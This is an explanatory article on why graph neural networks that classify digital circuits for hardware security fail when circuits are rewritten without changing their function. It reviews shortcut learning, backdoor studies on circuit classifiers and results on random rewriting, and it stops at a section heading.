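# Why graph neural networks that read circuit structure fail when a circuit is rewritten without changing its function, and which defences have been tried

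## How does a graph neural network read a circuit, and what does a rewrite change?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each node by repeatedly combining it with the vectors of neighbouring nodes. A digital circuit is easy to write as a graph, with logic gates as nodes and wires as edges, and since about 2021 researchers in hardware security have trained GNNs to classify circuits. Chip companies buy parts of their designs from other firms and often send the finished design to an outside factory, so several parties can copy a circuit or tamper with it. *Embracing Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Security* (Alrahis, Patnaik and colleagues, 2022) sorts the uses of GNNs in this field into four groups: detecting hardware Trojans (malicious logic hidden in a circuit, usually inactive until a rare event triggers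 it), detecting pirated designs, reverse engineering, and breaking logic locking. Logic locking protects a circuit by adding key-controlled gates so that it works correctly only with a secret key.

Different arrangements of gates can compute the same function. Replacing gates in a circuit with equivalent ones therefore leaves the chip's behaviour unchanged but gives the GNN a different graph, and its accuracy can drop sharply. A common explanation is shortcut learning, in which the network relies on wiring features that correlate with the correct label in the training data but no longer do so after the rewrite. Researchers have tried to prevent this by training on rewritten circuits, teaching networks what circuits compute, separating the relevant parts of a graph from the incidental ones, letting a model abstain, and proving limits on how much its output can change.

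### From gates to a graph

A logic gate has one or more inputs and one output, each carrying 0 or 1. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. An XOR gate outputs 1 when its inputs differ, and an XNOR gate outputs 1 when they match. A NOT gate, or inverter, turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. A truth table defines a gate completely by listing its output for every combination of inputs. A truth table can also define a whole circuit without memory, but it needs 2ⁿ rows for a circuit with n inputs.

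A netlist is a circuit written as a list of logic gates and the wires between them. Designers usually write code at the register-transfer level (RTL), which describes the operations on data as it moves between storage elements, and a synthesis tool translates it into gates. The translation removes much of what helps a human reader. A typical netlist no longer shows how the design was divided into named blocks, and it may contain thousands or millions of gates (Lashen, Alrahis and colleagues, 2023, *TrojanSAINT*).

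*GNN-RE* (Alrahis, Sengupta and colleagues, 2021) uses a typical method for turning a netlist into a graph. Every gate becomes a node and every wire between gates becomes an edge. Each node gets a starting vector that records how many wires enter and leave the gate, whether it touches the circuit's external inputs or outputs, and how many gates of each type lie within two steps of it. The edges have no direction, which makes passing information around the graph more efficient. *GNN-RE* argues that leaving out direction loses nothing, because the starting vector already includes the counts of incoming and outgoing wires. The 2022 survey, which shares several authors with *GNN-RE*, cautions that an undirected graph no longer distinguishes the gates that feed a given gate from the gates that it feeds, a distinction on which the circuit's function depends.

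### Message passing

Write h₀(v) for the starting vector of gate v, and N(v) for the set of its neighbours. Each layer of the network then performs one update. In GraphSAGE, a widely used architecture that the GNN-RE and TrojanSAINT papers both describe, layer l computes

mₗ(v) = the mean of hₗ₋₁(u) over all u in N(v)

hₗ(v) = σ( Wₗ mₗ(v) ‖ Bₗ hₗ₋₁(v) )

Here Wₗ and Bₗ are matrices learned during training, ‖ joins two vectors end to end, and σ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A node's new vector is a function of its old vector and the mean of its neighbours' old vectors. Other architectures use a sum or a maximum instead of the mean, or weight some neighbours more than others.

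The number of layers limits how far information can travel. After one layer, a gate's vector depends on the gate and its direct neighbours. Those neighbours' vectors now also contain information about their own neighbours, so the second layer gives the gate information from two steps (or "hops") away. After L layers, the vector depends only on gates within L hops, and changing a gate L + 1 hops away does not affect it. Some methods extend this reach slightly. GNN-RE's starting vectors already count gates two hops out, so L layers reach L + 2 hops. TrojanSAINT adds each gate's shortest distance to the circuit's inputs and outputs, which is a single number about structure that may be far away.

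A circuit's output can depend on gates far away from it. In the simplest kind of 64-bit adder, a carry can start at the lowest bit and ripple through all 64 positions before it determines the highest output bit. A GNN with two or three layers computes its vector for the last gate only from nearby gates, so the vector includes nothing from the other end of the chain. Adding layers helps, but computation can grow exponentially as the neighbourhood widens, so GNN designers tend to use few layers or train on sampled pieces of the graph.

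The network must then turn the last layer's vectors into a label. If the task is to label gates, a small classifier takes each gate's final vector and returns a probability for each class. If the task is to label a whole circuit, a step called readout first merges all the node vectors into one by taking the sum, mean or maximum of each entry across the nodes. *GNN4IP* (Yasaei, Yu and colleagues, 2021) uses readout to compute one vector for each of two circuits. It reports piracy when the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which lies between −1 and 1, exceeds a chosen threshold.

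### Functional equivalence and rewrites

Two circuits C and C′ with the same inputs and outputs are functionally equivalent if C(x) = C′(x) for every input x. A circuit with n input bits has 2ⁿ possible inputs, so deciding equivalence is hard in general for large circuits. For circuits with memory, the outputs must match for every sequence of inputs. A rewrite changes a circuit's gates and wires but keeps it functionally equivalent to the original.

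De Morgan's law supplies a familiar rewrite. It states that NOT (a AND b) equals (NOT a) OR (NOT b), so an AND gate followed by an inverter can give way to an OR gate with an inverter on each input. The third and sixth columns of the truth table agree in every row:

| a | b | NOT (a AND b) | NOT a | NOT b | (NOT a) OR (NOT b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
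| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An XOR gate can likewise give way to an XNOR gate with an inverter on one of its inputs, because inverting one input turns "the inputs differ" into "the inputs agree":

| a | b | a XOR b | NOT a | (NOT a) XNOR b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Simplest of all is the removal of two inverters in a row, since the second undoes the first:

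| a | NOT a | NOT (NOT a) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

Alrahis and Sinanoglu (2023) note in *Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Vulnerability Analysis* that any even number of inversions leaves a circuit's function intact. If a small part of a circuit is replaced with an equivalent one, the rest of the circuit receives the same signals, so the whole circuit remains equivalent. The same step can be repeated at thousands of other places in the netlist.

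A simple GNN with one layer and no trained weights shows the effect of a rewrite. The network updates each gate's vector by adding the mean of its neighbours' vectors. The starting vectors mark only the gate type: (1, 0, 0) for AND, (0, 1, 0) for OR and (0, 0, 1) for an inverter. The circuit for NOT (a AND b) has two nodes, an AND joined to an inverter, and both end up with the vector (1, 0, 1). The De Morgan version, (NOT a) OR (NOT b), has an OR joined to two inverters, and all three nodes end up with (0, 1, 1). Averaging the node vectors therefore gives (1, 0, 1) for the first circuit and (0, 1, 1) for the second, although their truth tables are identical. A trained network could still assign the same label to both vectors, but the update formula doesn't guarantee this, so the network would have to learn it from its training data or rely on extra features that describe function.

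Inserting two inverters on a wire does not change the gates at either end, but it moves them from one hop apart to three. This puts them out of each other's range in a two-layer network that starts from gate types alone. Rewrites can also change other quantities used in the starting vectors, such as the number of wires at a gate, the types of nearby gates and the distance to an input or output.

### What synthesis does

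Ordinary synthesis routinely performs rewrites like these. *ALMOST* (Chowdhury, Alrahis and colleagues, 2023) describes regular synthesis as tailored to area, power and delay. The tool looks for an equivalent netlist that is smaller, uses less power or settles faster. It removes redundant inverter pairs because they take up space and slow the signal. It applies De Morgan's law because some gates need fewer transistors than others. In the usual chip technology, for example, a two-input NAND gate (an AND with its output inverted) takes four transistors and a plain AND takes six.

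A rewrite can change much more than a gate or two. An adder that passes its carry from bit to bit is small but slow, so a designer who needs speed can use one that computes the carries in groups and returns the same sums. The GNN-RE paper shows the graphs of three 64-bit adders with different designs, and they look quite different from each other. A company that tightens its speed target, or moves to a factory with a different library of standard gates, will get a rewritten netlist from unchanged source code. A rewrite is therefore not in itself a sign of an attack, and a classifier meant for practical use has to handle rewrites even when nobody is trying to fool it.

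### Five classifiers and what their authors claimed

GNN-RE, GNN4IP, TrojanSAINT, *GNN4TJ* and *OMLA* recur throughout the research on rewriting. *GNN4TJ* presented a Trojan detector (Yasaei, Yu and Al Faruque, 2021), and *OMLA* presented a GNN that attacks logic locking (Alrahis, Patnaik and colleagues, 2022). The claims made for the five systems date from 2021 to 2023.

| Classifier | What it predicts | Input | Claimed result |
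|---|---|---|---|
| GNN-RE (2021) | The module each gate belongs to, such as an adder or a multiplier | Netlist | 98.82% average accuracy |
| GNN4IP (2021) | Whether one of two designs is a copy of the other | Pair of designs, as RTL code or netlists | 96% accuracy overall (97.21% on RTL code, 94.61% on netlists) |
| GNN4TJ (2021) | Whether a design contains a Trojan | RTL code | 97% of infected designs detected |
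| OMLA (2022) | The key bit, 0 or 1, at each key-controlled gate | Surroundings of that gate in a locked netlist | Up to 97.22% of key bits correct |
| TrojanSAINT (2023) | Whether each gate is part of a Trojan | Netlist | 78% of Trojan gates and 85% of benign gates correct in a realistic test; 98% and 96% in a "best case" |

These percentages measure different things under different conditions. GNN-RE's figure comes from designs that combine adders, multipliers, subtractors, comparators and control logic, and the largest collection has 37 designs and 104,727 gates. Information from neighbouring gates matters a good deal to the result. According to the 2022 survey by Alrahis and colleagues, the GNN reached 98.87%, while a support vector machine (an older kind of classifier) that received the same starting vectors but no messages from neighbouring gates reached 81.43%. The GNN-RE designs were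 synthesised with one commercial tool and one library of standard gates, so the high figure is little evidence of how the GNN would perform on netlists produced with a different tool or library.

GNN4IP and GNN4TJ read a circuit as a data-flow graph, in which the nodes are signals, constants and operations, and each edge shows that one value depends on another. For GNN4IP, Yasaei and colleagues formed 85,725 pairs of designs from 390 RTL files and 143 netlists and kept a fifth of the pairs for testing. About 78% of the pairs were of different designs, so always answering "no piracy" would have been about 78% accurate. Because the data was split by pairs, the same circuit could also appear in both training and testing.

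The GNN4IP paper compared six benchmark circuits with obfuscated versions, which had a more complicated structure but the same behaviour, and found an average similarity above 0.99 for every benchmark. It concluded that the network learns a circuit's behaviour and resists attempts to disguise a stolen design. This conclusion may be too strong, because the network had probably trained on many of the same circuits. The six groups contain 143 circuits in total, the same as the number of netlists in the whole dataset.

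For GNN4TJ, the 97% is recall, the share of infected designs that the detector catches, and it does not count false alarms. *Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks* (Yasaei, Chen and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from RTL code to netlists and reported the same 97% for RTL code and 84% for netlists. When Alrahis and Sinanoglu trained GNN4TJ themselves and tested it on three families of circuits left out of training, its accuracy was 80%, 80% and 87.5%. These figures are less favourable, but they do not contradict the 97%, because accuracy also counts false alarms.

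TrojanSAINT has the widest gap between its two sets of results. In the realistic test, Lashen and colleagues excluded the design being tested from training, along with its close relatives in nearly all cases. In the "best case", they used the same circuits to tune the system and to test it, which they acknowledge is less realistic. Even the lower figures make the system look somewhat better than it is, because Trojan gates average only 1.94% of the gates in these benchmarks. At that rate, a detector that catches 78% of Trojan gates and wrongly flags 15% of benign gates raises about ten false alarms for each Trojan gate it finds.

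OMLA exploits a weakness in a common form of logic locking, in which the designer inserts an XOR or XNOR gate on a wire, with one bit of the secret key as its second input. An XOR gate passes the signal unchanged when the key bit is 0, and an XNOR gate does so when it is 1, so in the simplest version of the scheme the gate type reveals the key bit. Designers can run synthesis again to hide this connection, for instance by replacing an XOR with an XNOR plus an inverter. But synthesis leaves regular patterns in the surrounding gates, which OMLA learns to recognise. It extracts the neighbourhood of each key-controlled gate, labels every gate in it with its distance from that gate, and uses the result to predict whether the key bit is 0 or 1. The 97.22% accuracy is the highest the paper reports. *AttackGNN* (Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues, 2024), which later misled all five classifiers with rewritten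 circuits, puts OMLA's claimed accuracy at 89.55%.

Whether such a failure does harm depends on who is using the network. A Trojan detector or piracy detector that fails on a rewritten circuit misses the Trojan or the pirated design. If OMLA fails, the key stays secret, so the chip's owner benefits from the rewrite.

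## Why would the network learn local structure instead of function?

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, such as real-world use. They argue that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of shortcut learning. They also suspect that learners in general are prone to it, because researchers in comparative psychology and education have long known of related problems.

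*NetDeTox* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) similarly claims that GNNs used in hardware security learn circuit motifs (small recurring patterns of connected gates), and that this reliance on motifs lets even small rewrites mislead them. The paper uses this claim as the premise for an attack, so the claim needs separate evidence.

### A causal diagram for graphs

*Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification* (Sui, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents the problem as a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. G is the graph, C is the part of it that determines the correct label, and S is a shortcut, a part that only correlates with the label. R is the vector the network computes for the graph, and Y is the network's prediction.

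C ← G → S

C → R ← S

R → Y

Their example is a network that predicts whether a molecule causes genetic mutations. Certain groups of atoms, such as nitrogen dioxide, make a molecule do this, but carbon rings do not. If most of the mutation-causing molecules in the training data also contain carbon rings, the network can reach high accuracy by detecting rings, but it then misclassifies harmless molecules that have them.

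Because S influences R, the path C ← G → S → R → Y connects C to the prediction even if the network makes no use of C. To remove this path, Sui and colleagues consider how the prediction would respond if someone set C and let S vary independently of it:

P(Y | do(C)) = Σₛ P(Y | C, s) P(s)

The sum runs over all shortcut parts s and weights each one by its frequency in the whole dataset, not by how often it accompanies a particular C. Carbon rings would then get the same weight whether or not a molecule contains nitrogen dioxide. Some graph training methods try to approximate this sum.

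The diagram fits circuits poorly in one respect, because a circuit's function comes from all its gates together, not from one identifiable part like the nitrogen dioxide in a molecule. A rewrite can replace every gate without changing the function. A better diagram for circuits would show two causes of the netlist: the function and the synthesis flow (the tool, its settings and the library of gates). If the task concerns function, the label depends only on the function, so any motif that comes from the synthesis flow can act as a shortcut.

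### One synthesis flow, few structures

When one tool with one gate library produces all the training netlists, each function appears in only a few structures. If every adder in the data contains a certain motif and no comparator does, a network can label them correctly either by detecting the motif or by determining what each circuit computes. Both rules give the same training error, even with more data from the same flow. If the test set also comes from that flow, the published accuracy is the same whichever rule the network has learned.

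The motif rule is much easier for a message-passing network to represent, because one or two layers can cover a motif of two or three gates but not a function such as a long addition.

Real datasets come close to this situation. One commercial tool and one library produced all the netlists for the module classifier GNN-RE. Five years later, Cai, Li and colleagues trained GNN-RE on new data in *Wrong Code, Right Structure* (2026), and they also used a single tool and library for all their training and test circuits. The match is not perfect, because the same operation appears at several bit widths and the tool optimises it differently depending on the circuit around it.

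Other flows would produce different graphs from the same functions, and restricting the types of gate does not solve the problem. *Efficient NPN Classification for Large Functions using Graph Neural Network* (2026) uses circuits made only of AND gates and inverters, and groups functions that can be made identical by reordering or inverting their inputs or inverting their output. Even with only these gates, one function can have many different graphs, which makes it hard for a GNN to learn consistent vectors for equivalent functions.

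### A worked example

The circuit (a XOR b) AND c outputs 1 when a and b differ and c is 1. It forms part of the carry logic in a common adder. Equality comparators, which check whether two numbers match bit by bit, often feed XNOR gates into AND gates instead. A simple classifier could decide whether an AND gate belongs to an adder or a comparator by counting the gates directly connected to it.

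The AND gate's count is (1, 0, 0) in the order (XOR, XNOR, INV), where INV is an inverter. Suppose training has produced the weights (2, −2, 0) and a positive score means "adder". The score is 2 × 1 − 2 × 0 + 0 × 0 = 2, so the classifier correctly answers "adder".

Replacing the XOR gate with an XNOR gate that has an inverter on one input leaves the truth table unchanged. Both versions output 1 only when c = 1 and exactly one of a and b is 1. But the XNOR gate is now the only gate directly connected to the AND gate, since the inverter is one step further away. The count therefore becomes (0, 1, 0), the score falls to −2, and the classifier's output changes to "comparator".

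The weights are illustrative and do not come from a trained network. But if the training flow always built adders with XOR gates and comparators with XNOR gates, these weights would classify every training example correctly, and no example would favour better weights.

Counting gates over two steps, as GNN-RE does, brings the inverter into view. The rewritten circuit then has the count (0, 1, 1), and its score is still −2. Different weights could give both versions of the adder circuit the same score, provided that

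w(XOR) = w(XNOR) + w(INV).

The comparator circuit (a XNOR b) AND c has a rewrite of its own, which uses an XOR gate and an inverter. For its two versions to score the same, the weights must also satisfy

w(XNOR) = w(XOR) + w(INV).

Adding the two equations gives w(INV) = 0, so w(XOR) = w(XNOR). With these weights, neither rewrite changes the score, but the score also no longer distinguishes the adder circuit from the comparator circuit. A weighted sum of gate counts therefore cannot both stay the same under these rewrites and tell the two circuits apart. A network with non-linear layers can, for example by computing whether the number of inversions is odd or even, but it would need training examples that reward this.

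### Planting a motif in the training data

Researchers can test whether a GNN will follow a motif that has no effect on function by planting one in its training data, which security researchers call a backdoor attack. The attacker adds the motif to some training circuits and gives those circuits the same label, whatever their true class. At test time, the attacker adds the motif to new circuits and checks whether the network returns that label. In the hardware studies, the attacker is usually an outside company that trains the network for a customer.

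Alrahis, Patnaik and colleagues ran the first such experiment on circuits in *PoisonedGNN* (2023). They planted motifs in the training data of two detectors, with the label "no piracy" for the piracy detector GNN4IP and "no Trojan" for the Trojan detector GNN4TJ. They confirmed that the modified circuits had the same function as the originals.

The piracy data consisted of 74 netlists, all versions of three benchmark circuits, which gave 2,701 pairs. An unpoisoned GNN4IP classified every test pair correctly. When the motif made up 2% of a circuit's nodes, the attack succeeded on 67.42% of the modified test samples if 10% of the training graphs carried the motif, and on 100% if 60% did. A larger motif needed less poisoned data. When it made up 20% of the nodes, the attack always succeeded with 20% of the training graphs poisoned. The network still classified every unmodified pair correctly,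 including the pirated ones.

The Trojan results are harder to interpret. Each of the three datasets had only 29 circuits, with five or eight used for testing, so a single circuit changes the result by 20 or 12.5 percentage points. The motifs were also large, at 20% to 50% of the original circuit's nodes. The average success rate was 83.06% for the smallest motifs and 100% for motifs at 30%. But with the smallest motifs, average accuracy on unmodified circuits dropped to 56.67%, from 82.5% for the unpoisoned detectors. Some of the apparent success may therefore come from detectors that are worse overall and label too many circuits as clean.

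Alrahis and colleagues also ran RTL code with and without the motif through ordinary synthesis. The netlists were identical because the tool had removed the motif as redundant logic. The poisoned GNN4TJ had thus based its predictions on a detail of the source code that would not be present in the chip.

The BadGNN attack, which Alrahis and Sinanoglu presented in the same year, is a weaker test of the shortcut account because the Trojan detector itself never came to depend on the motif. They left the detector unchanged and trained a second GNN only to recognise the motif. A fixed rule then reported a Trojan only if the detector found one and the second network found no motif. The attack succeeded on 80% to 87.5% of test circuits with motifs of 20% and on all of them with motifs of 50%, which shows that a GNN can recognise the motif when trained to do so.

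*GRAFT* (Kazemi Abharian and Pudukotai Dinakarrao, June 2026) reported higher success rates with a different kind of motif and less poisoned data. With 5% to 15% of the training graphs poisoned, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time against GNN4IP and 98% to 100% of the time against GNN4TJ. Accuracy on circuits that contain the motif, which *GRAFT* calls "backdoor accuracy", fell to between 17% and 25% for piracy detection and about 30% for Trojan detection. *PoisonedGNN* uses the same term for accuracy on unmodified circuits, so the two sets of figures are not comparable. *GRAFT* checked that the motifs preserved function by simulating 100,000 input combinations. This is good evidence but not a proof of equivalence, because the benchmark c432 alone has 36 inputs, which allow about 69 billion combinations.

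The piracy experiment in *PoisonedGNN* is the clearest of these results. It shows that a GNN can treat a functionally irrelevant motif as decisive while working normally on inputs without it, but not that GNNs do so after ordinary training. The attackers had relabelled some pirated pairs as "no piracy", so the network could not fit its training labels without using the motif. In shortcut learning, the motif and the function both fit the labels, and backdoor experiments provide little evidence about which one the network will learn.

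### Evidence from normally trained networks

Cai and colleagues come closer to this question, although they set out to solve a shortage of training data. They had language models write RTL code for the kinds of circuit in GNN-RE's training set and did not check whether the code worked. They discarded unusually small netlists and used a pretrained circuit network to keep those that resembled a correct design. They then trained GNN-RE on 22 of these circuits and tested it on the usual designs.

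GNN-RE scored almost the same after training on unverified circuits as on verified ones. Its F1-micro, which equals accuracy when each gate has exactly one label, was 97.10% with the verified set and averaged 96.87% over five unverified sets, the best of which gave 98.23%. Learning the task apparently did not require functionally correct circuits. Cai and colleagues conclude that circuits with functional errors can keep the structural patterns that indicate what the designer intended.

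This suggests that the shortcut account is right, but the evidence has gaps. Many of the unverified circuits may have worked. Even a multiplier with one mistake contains many small pieces that compute what they should, so the network could have learned the function of those pieces. The unverified sets also had more gates than the verified one, which may have made up for some loss of quality.

Another of their experiments counts against the most extreme version of the account. They trained GNN-RE on the original, verified circuits and tested it on functionally equivalent ones with different designs, such as adders that compute their carries in groups. Accuracy was 92.78%, about four points below the 97.10% on the usual test designs. A network that had only memorised the layouts of its training circuits would surely have done much worse. However, the same tool and library produced both the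 training and the test netlists, so patterns of a few gates typical of that synthesis flow could have appeared in both. Under the single-flow argument, accuracy should fall mainly when the flow changes, which this experiment did not test.

Explanation methods estimate which features of the input influenced a prediction. *SALTY* (2025) applies one to a GNN for Trojan detection, and the results indicate that the detector responds to adjacent, connected AND gates. This makes sense because many Trojans have a trigger that activates only on a rare combination of signals, and a group of AND gates is a natural way to build one. *Node-wise Hardware Trojan Detection Based on Graph Learning* (Hasegawa, Yamashita et al., 2021) gives the example of a trigger made of seven two-input AND gates. If it has eight independent inputs and each is 1 half of the time, the output is 1 with probability 1/256.

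The cluster of AND gates is therefore a reasonable clue to suspicious behaviour, but a rewrite can replace it with an equivalent trigger made of other gates that fires just as rarely. SALTY's explanations are consistent with a detector that has learned the AND-gate pattern, but the detector's design limits what they can reveal. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou, 2026) reports that SALTY describes each gate with 125 features of its local surroundings. An explanation can rank only the features that a model receives, so it will point to local structure if the model has little else to use.

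Whitten and colleagues give a further reason to be cautious about explanations of a detector's predictions. They trained a detector made of decision trees and applied two explanation methods to its predictions for 11,392 gates. LIME fits a simple model to the detector's behaviour near a given input, and SHAP divides the prediction among the features by a rule from game theory. The correlation between their rankings of the features was only 0.30, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Since both methods were explaining the same detector, at least one often described it poorly. The detector was not a GNN and used just five structural features, but there is little reason to expect better agreement on a more complicated model.

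### Rival explanations

Accuracy could also fall after a rewrite because of ordinary distribution shift. Many models do worse when the test data differ from their training data, whether or not they rely on a misleading feature. The definition of a shortcut by Geirhos and colleagues does not separate the two cases very well, since it covers almost any rule that fails outside its benchmark. The shortcut explanation is more specific than distribution shift only if it identifies the feature involved.

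If a GNN identifies comparators by XNOR gates next to AND gates, then adding this motif to adders should make the network label them as comparators. If the network fails only because the inputs are unfamiliar, its errors would be expected to scatter over many classes. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by taking a normally trained network, inserting motifs typical of one class into circuits of another, and checking which wrong labels result. The backdoor studies did this only for motifs that the researchers had planted.

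Another possible reason is that a shallow GNN lacks the expressive power to compute a large circuit's function, which would leave it only local structure to learn. Hasegawa and colleagues examine what GNNs can represent in Trojan detection. A GNN that receives only gate types gives the same vector to two gates with identical surroundings, wherever they are in the circuit, as in a counter built from several copies of a one-bit counter. Hasegawa and colleagues add each gate's distance to the circuit's inputs and outputs, the direction of each wire, and the probability that a gate outputs 0 or 1. They prove that these additions let a GNN distinguish strictly more gates. For simplicity, the proof assumes that the network never maps different inputs to the same output.

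To handle rewrites, however, a network must give the same answer for graphs that look different. A more expressive network can distinguish more gates, so it can also separate equivalent circuits more finely. Expressive power lets a network represent function but does nothing to make it learn to do so. Hasegawa and colleagues point out that a Trojan's structure is easy to change while keeping its function, and they hoped that a sufficiently general representation would place such versions close together.

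The input features may also contribute. GNN-RE's starting vectors include counts of nearby gate types, so local motifs are available before training. These vectors contain most of the information needed for the standard test, since the support vector machine that used nothing else still labelled about four gates in five correctly. The 2022 survey by Alrahis and colleagues describes a later study of reverse engineering on rewritten circuits, in which a GNN became more accurate when features that reflect function were added to GNN-RE's, so at least part of the weakness comes from the choice of input features.

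These explanations can all be true at once, and they are compatible with shortcut learning. Features that count gates make a motif easy to use, a shallow network makes function hard to compute, and training on a single synthesis flow removes any penalty for relying on the motif. When the flow changes, the test circuits are also unlike those the network was trained on. Researchers can partly separate the causes by changing one at a time. For instance, if the same architecture with the same features regains its accuracy after training on circuits from many flows, limited expressive power cannot have been the main problem.

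### Does function determine the label?

All of this applies only when the correct label depends on what the circuit computes. In some of the tasks it does not, so a drop in accuracy has a different meaning there.

OMLA, the GNN that predicts the secret key of a locked circuit, is the clearest exception. If the original design uses a wire w at some point, it can be locked with a gate that computes w XOR k, where k is one bit of the key. The correct key bit is 0, because w XOR 0 = w. A design that uses NOT w at the same point can be locked with an XNOR gate, for which the correct key bit is 1. This gate computes (NOT w) XNOR k, which equals w XOR k for every value of w and k, so the two locked circuits have the same function but opposite keys.

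An attacker therefore cannot learn the key bit from the circuit's function, except by guessing which of the two original designs is more plausible. OMLA relies on the traces that synthesis leaves around the key-controlled gate. A thorough rewrite destroys these traces, and afterwards even an ideal attack would do no better than chance. Wang and colleagues accordingly count a rewrite as a complete success when OMLA's accuracy is about 50%. Calling this shortcut learning would be misleading, because the network had been using the only evidence available. The term fits better when a rewrite changes the form of the traces without destroying them, so that a network trained on the new form could still find the key.

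Piracy is a mixed case, because the label depends on a circuit's history. If two companies independently design circuits with the same function, a detector that compared only functions would wrongly flag one of the circuits as a copy. Structure is legitimate evidence here, just as shared wording is evidence of plagiarism. Alrahis and colleagues describe the structure of a design as its signature in GNN4IP. But a stolen circuit is still stolen after a rewrite, so a detector should still catch it. It therefore has to rely on structural similarities that survive rewriting and that independent designers would be unlikely to produce. If a rewrite removes all of these, the netlist no longer contains evidence of copying.

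The data used to train and test GNN4IP in the backdoor studies cannot show which kind of evidence the network uses. They contain 23, 22 and 29 versions of the three benchmark circuits. The 890 pairs labelled as piracy are all the pairs of versions of the same benchmark, and the other 1,811 pairs all combine different benchmarks. No pair consists of independent designs with the same function. A network could achieve perfect accuracy by comparing function, comparing structure, or recognising three familiar circuits. The pirated pairs include obfuscated versions, which Alrahis and colleagues explain represent a thief's alterations to a stolen design. Training on these pairs rewards the network for ignoring the particular changes in the data, but not necessarily others.

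Function matters more directly for Trojans, because a rewritten Trojan leaks the same secrets or disrupts the chip in the same way, so its label should not change. But whether a circuit is malicious also depends on what the chip is supposed to do. For example, a legitimate debugging feature that responds to a long password can be as rarely active as a Trojan trigger. GNN4TJ and TrojanSAINT have no specification of the intended behaviour, so they must classify circuits by their resemblance to known Trojans. If a rewrite removes that resemblance but leaves the malicious behaviour, the detector makes a real error, and the shortcut account is a plausible explanation.

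GNN-RE's task depends on function more than the others do, because a circuit that adds is an adder however its gates are arranged. The labels of individual gates are less certain. Each gate is labelled with the source-code module it came from, and some modules share much of their function. A subtractor, for example, is essentially an adder with one input inverted and an extra 1 added. Cai and colleagues keep the modules separate during synthesis and merge them only afterwards, so that each gate has a known origin. A later rewrite can combine logic from both sides of a module boundary, and the new gates there may have no single correct label. Some errors in a test on rewritten circuits may reflect this ambiguity rather than a fault in the network.

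## How much accuracy does random rewriting cost?

Zhao and Shamsi (2022), in *Graph Neural Network based Netlist Operator Detection under Circuit Rewriting*, tested a GNN that labels each gate with the operation it belongs to, nearly the same task as GNN-RE's. A buyer could use such labels to check a design from an untrusted supplier for hidden logic, while a designer who wants to conceal what a circuit does would prefer them to be wrong. Zhao and Shamsi trained the network on ordinary synthesised circuits, then rewrote a growing share of the gates at random and measured how many labels it still got right.

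Formal methods can find a given operation with certainty, whatever gates it consists of, but they can take impractically long on large circuits. A GNN is a faster but less reliable substitute.

### The circuits and the network

Zhao and Shamsi wrote a program that generated 2,590 designs. Each design starts with 4 to 16 input words of 2 to 8 bits. The program picks two words at random, applies one of six operations (multiplication, addition, comparison, or bitwise AND, OR or XOR) and adds the result to the pool of available words. Yosys, an open-source synthesis tool, then translates the design into gates. Zhao and Shamsi configured Yosys to preserve the wires between operations so that they could trace every gate back to one operation.

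They then selected between 10% and 90% of the gates at random and applied De Morgan's law and the XOR/XNOR swap described earlier, both of which add inverters. A clean-up step removed inverter pairs across the whole circuit and merged some of the remaining inverters into neighbouring gates, so gates outside the selection could also change. Their program carried the labels through both steps.

The classifier was a graph convolutional network (GCN) with three layers. Each layer of a GCN computes

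hₗ(v) = σ( Wₗ Σᵤ hₗ₋₁(u) / √(d(u) d(v)) )

where the sum runs over gate v and its neighbours, and d(v) is the number of neighbours of v plus one. Unlike GraphSAGE, a GCN applies the same matrix to a gate's own vector and to its neighbours' vectors.

Random guessing among six classes would label 16.6% of the gates correctly, but this is a weak baseline because the classes are unlikely to be equal in size. An 8-bit multiplier can take a few hundred gates, while an 8-bit XOR takes eight. Always answering "multiplication" might therefore score well above 16.6%, even though the program chose multiplication less often than the other operations. Zhao and Shamsi do not report how many gates each class has.

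### Accuracy on rewritten circuits

The simplest version of the network received only each gate's type. Another version also received GNN-RE's features, except that Zhao and Shamsi counted nearby gates one hop away instead of two. Neither version was trained on rewritten circuits.

| Gates selected for rewriting | Extra gates | Accuracy with gate type only | Accuracy with GNN-RE features |
|---|---|---|---|
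| None | 0% | 80.9% | 90.2% |
| 10% | 11% | 70.1% | 80.8% |
| 20% | 24% | 60.5% | 70.6% |
| 40% | 49% | 47.9% | 57.1% |
| 60% | 75% | 40.9% | 49.1% |
| 80% | 100% | 37.0% | 44.2% |
| 90% | 113% | 36.0% | 42.5% |

Rewriting the first 10% of the gates lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points with either set of features, and rewriting the next 10% lowered it by about ten more. After that, the losses became smaller. GNN-RE's features improved accuracy at every level of rewriting but did not slow the decline, which was 48 points with them and 45 without. This would be expected, since the features count gate types and the rewrites change those counts.

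The extra gates complicate these figures because accuracy is the share of correct labels among all gates in the rewritten circuit, including the added inverters. With GNN-RE's features, the network labels about 90 of every 100 gates correctly in the original circuits. At the 10% level, those 100 gates become about 111, and the network labels 80.8% of them correctly, which is still about 90. At the 90% level, they become about 213, and the 42.5% it labels correctly is also about 90. At the levels in between, it labels at least 85 gates correctly per 100 original gates.

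The network could have produced these figures by labelling the original gates almost as well as before and getting nearly all the added inverters wrong, or by mislabelling many of the original gates and getting some of the inverters right. Zhao and Shamsi do not report separate accuracies for original and added gates, so we cannot tell from their results which happened. The difference matters because an analyst who could ignore the inverters might still have a usable map of the circuit in the first case but not in the second.

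### Features that describe function

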